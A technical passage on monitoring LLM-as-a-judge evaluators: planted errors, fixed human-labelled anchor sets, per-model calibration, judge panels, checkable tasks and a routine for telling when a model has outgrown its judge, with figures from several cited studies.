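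Mistakes planted by quick edits are likely to be easier to catch than most of a strong model's own. If someone changes one digit in the middle of a solution and leaves the rest alone, the next line contradicts it. To plant a mistake in the new model's own style, an operator could cut one of its correct solutions short, add a wrong step, and let the model continue from there. The operator would keep only the solutions that end in a wrong answer, because the model sometimes notices the mistake and corrects it.

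*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) shows how to check whether artificial mistakes match real ones. The researchers collected 100 solutions in which a model had made a real multiplication mistake. They cut each one off just before the mistake and drew 10,000 wrong steps from their error generator. Nearly all of the real mistakes appeared at least once among the artificial ones. This check is easy for multiplication because a wrong step is a wrong number. Two flawed legal arguments rarely match word for word, so someone would have to decide whether they contain the same kind of mistake.

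Planted errors can only cover mistakes that someone thought of. If an audit turns up a new kind of mistake, the operator should add it to the planted set.

### Fixed sets of human-labelled answers

Providers sometimes update the model behind a judge without announcing it, so a change in verdicts may come from the judge rather than the evaluated model. Li tells these apart with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people labelled before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one anchor drawn at random, and a test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. A second test checks the scores of new answers for a fall in quality.

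The anchors and their labels never change, so Li can prove that only a change in the judge can shift the average gap, apart from a controlled chance of false alarm. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the quality test, or within a set period after it, the system attributes the problem to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes a quality alarm to the product.

Li tried this with a real update, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, by no more than 0.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the anchor test detected the change in 60 runs on each of two datasets.

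| Anchors | How often the judge re-scored one | Detected, chat answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

A small anchor set can also lead the operator to blame the product for a change in the judge. When Li made the judge much harsher, the 50-anchor version reacted so slowly that the quality alarm sounded first, and the system attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the chat answers. An operator who trusted that result would have withdrawn a model that had nothing wrong with it.

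Because an anchor set is fixed, it can show that a judge has changed but not that a model has outgrown it. Suppose an unchanged judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers in an anchor set collected from last year's model. It will still reject about 70% of them next year, even if it rejects only 35% of the new model's wrong answers. The quality test wouldn't help either, because it relies on the judge's scores. If the judge gives the new model's polished mistakes high scores, quality will appear to have improved.

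An operator therefore has to refresh the set with the new model's outputs. Li recommends periodic refreshes because people's standards may also change, leaving the old labels out of date. The new anchors should be a random sample of the new model's answers, because a sample from the review queue would contain only cases the judge doubted. The old anchors are still worth keeping, because if the judge scores them as before but does worse on the new ones, the judge hasn't changed and the answers have become harder to grade.

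### A separate calibration for each evaluated model

Labels for a new model's answers cost money, so operators may prefer to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what this does to estimates of accuracy. The usual correction is the formula given earlier, which works out the share of correct answers from the share the judge accepts. If the judge's rates differ for the new model, the estimate is off by

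[p × (TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − p) × (TNR_old − TNR_new)] / J,

where p is the true share of correct answers and J = TPR_old + TNR_old − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the earlier example, this comes to 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.6, or the 7 points by which the formula overestimated the model's accuracy. The same mismatch with a J of 0.2 would produce an error of 20 points.

Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and maths questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

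| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected, one calibration per model | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, one calibration per model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the shared calibration made the better model look 33 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval of −49 to −19, which excluded the correct ranking. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. Calibrating the same formula separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better.

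The method in the last row starts from the accuracy people measured on a small labelled sample. It adjusts this figure by how much more or less often the judge accepts the model's other answers than those in the sample, and gives the adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. In biology, it picked the right winner but overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each evaluated model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing a calibration. A small difference doesn't justify sharing one, because in maths the difference was within the margin of error and the shared calibration still gave the wrong winner.

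A judge's confidence also needs separate calibration. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured thirteen judges on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarising. They fitted a recalibration on one kind of task and applied it to another. Platt scaling, a common method, made the confidences less accurate than the original ones in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling did so in 13% of cases, or 9% when it was fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task. The experiment changed the task rather than the evaluated model, but it suggests that even a few labels from the right source help.

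A formal guarantee requires far more labels. Afrin and Shihab also built a test that certifies when a transferred calibration has failed, but even with 1,024 labels it caught only 13% of the failures.

Like temperature scaling, other common recalibrations can't make a judge better at finding errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing map, meaning one that keeps confidence scores in the same order, leaves discrimination unchanged. If a new model's wrong answers receive the same confidence as its right ones, recalibration will lower both together, and the operator can only choose how many answers to withhold.

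Recalibration can also change the abstention rate by itself. In one of their tests, a judge gave a verdict only if its confidence was at least 0.5. Recalibrating it on the other kinds of task raised abstention from 26% to 63%, even though the judge and the answers stayed the same. An operator should record each recalibration beside the abstention rate, or a jump like this could look like a sign that the judge has fallen behind.

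### Panels of judges

An operator can check for errors without labels by having a panel of judges grade the same answers and counting how often they disagree. As with the three judges in K-Bench, this gives a minimum number of errors but misses any mistake that every judge on the panel makes.

On MATH-500, the competition maths problems that Iyengar studied, about a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges on the panel. An operator who escalated only close votes would have let those roughly 3,700 answers through.

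Asking more judges barely changed the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar found that it rose from 50.7% with one randomly chosen judge to 53.4% with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did. Without labelled answers, an operator can't know whether extra calls will help.

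A panel of judges can give stable scores and still be inaccurate. *EngTrace* removed each judge from the same family as the evaluated model, in case it favoured that model, and the panel's scores changed by at most 0.006. Yet each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it graded, excluding responses from Llama 3.1 70B.

A second judge is most useful for deciding which verdicts people should label. Suppose a judge delivers 10,000 verdicts and a different judge disagrees with 800 of them (invented numbers). People label 100 of the disagreements and find that the first judge was wrong in 60. They also label 100 of the 9,200 agreements and find 3 errors. The estimated total is 480 errors among the disagreements and 276 among the agreements, or 7.6% of all verdicts. Without the second sample, the operator would have missed the 276. The estimate for the agreements is rough, since another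 sample of 100 could easily have contained 1 error or 6, so any extra labels should go there.

Operators could also monitor disagreement, as Nguyen and colleagues' method does for ordinary classifiers, and treat a rise as a reason to audit.

### Answers that nobody available can grade

Audits, anchors and per-model calibration all rely on people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is already difficult for some tasks. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet they caught fewer of the inserted bugs than AI critics did. They often did not know the software libraries involved. At 50 minutes each, labelling 150 verdicts would take 125 hours.

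Critic models can help people grade answers. McAleese and colleagues ran one on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated flawless. When the critic pointed to a problem, a person who looked again gave a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, but it shows that one person's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. Critics also report bugs that don't exist, but people working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. But a critic with the same blind spots as the judge won't direct anyone to the mistakes that matter most.

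When nobody can grade the answers, the operator can test the judge on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known final answer, code with thorough tests, and formal proofs that a computer can verify. The new model attempts the tasks, the judge grades the attempts without seeing the answer key, and the program determines which are correct. This gives the judge's true positive and true negative rates on the new model's real mistakes, along with its confidence in each verdict, without human graders. Iyengar, for example, ran 80,403 programs against a full set of tests to find which ones were correct.

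The program that checks the answers can also fall behind. The original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar could measure this only because other researchers had written a much larger set of tests for the same tasks. An operator relying on the original tests would have counted many of GPT-4o's wrong programs as right and marked down any judge that correctly rejected them.

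It is also unclear how far the results apply to other tasks. Iyengar found that the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Using one average rate for all GPQA questions roughly doubled the predicted benefit of extra judges. Afrin and Shihab found that a judge's discrimination score differed by 0.12 on average between pairs of tasks, though some of that difference is chance because each task had only 40 questions. A judge that misses most of a model's subtle maths mistakes probably misses subtle mistakes in its legal or medical advice too. A good result in maths is weaker evidence about other subjects, because the judge may know less about them.

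### A monitoring routine

An operator can run all these checks at a reasonable cost by doing most of the work when the evaluated model changes. Before the new model goes into use, the judge grades the model's attempts at checkable tasks and a set of answers in the model's style with planted errors. The operator records the judge's true negative rate, along with its abstention rate on right answers and on wrong answers. People then label a few hundred of the new model's ordinary answers, drawn at random. The operator uses these labeled answers to recalibrate the judge and set a new threshold, and keeps some as new anchors.

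After launch, the judge keeps re-scoring old and new anchors, the operator tracks the full confidence histogram along with the abstention rate, and people keep auditing a random sample of delivered verdicts. In the earlier example of a company with 500 reviews a day, using 30 of them for audits would provide 150 audited verdicts in five days. The company should reserve these 30 in advance, because otherwise a long queue will use them up when the audit matters most.

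Interpretation starts with the old anchors, because a change in the judge can affect all the other measurements. The catch rate in the table is the share of the new model's mistakes that the judge rejects, measured on planted errors and checkable tasks.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores on old anchors shift | Someone changed the judge, its prompt or its settings | Restore the earlier version, or repeat all the launch checks with the new one |
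| Abstention flat or falling, audited errors up, catch rate down | The model has outgrown its judge | Stop relying on the judge's acceptances for important cases, and replace or repair it |
| Abstention up, audited errors and catch rate steady | Harder questions, closer comparisons or an unfamiliar style | Have the judge grade an older model's answers to the same questions, and add reviewers without lowering the threshold |
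| Abstention and audited errors both up | The judge notices only some of its new mistakes | Raise the threshold at once, then recalibrate on the new model's answers |
| Audited errors steady, catch rate down | The model makes fewer mistakes, or the auditors miss them too | Have specialists relabel some audited answers, and stop using the judge to find rare, serious mistakes |
| Audited errors up, catch rate steady | The planted errors don't resemble the real ones, or the judge rejects more right answers | Sort the audited errors by type and add the missing types to the planted set |

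If a model has outgrown its judge, the easiest repair to try is a new threshold. This is enough if the judge has only become too lenient, which the operator can check using the labelled answers from the launch. Otherwise, the operator can retrain the judge on the new model's answers, buy a stronger one, or return to the old model in the meantime. After any repair, the judge should go through the launch checks again before its acceptances count.

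If every measurement is steady, the judge can stay in use, but the audits should continue. An audit of 150 verdicts misses a rise from 5% to 10% about one time in five, and a smaller rise more often. Two audits of that size would both miss the larger rise about one time in twenty-five.
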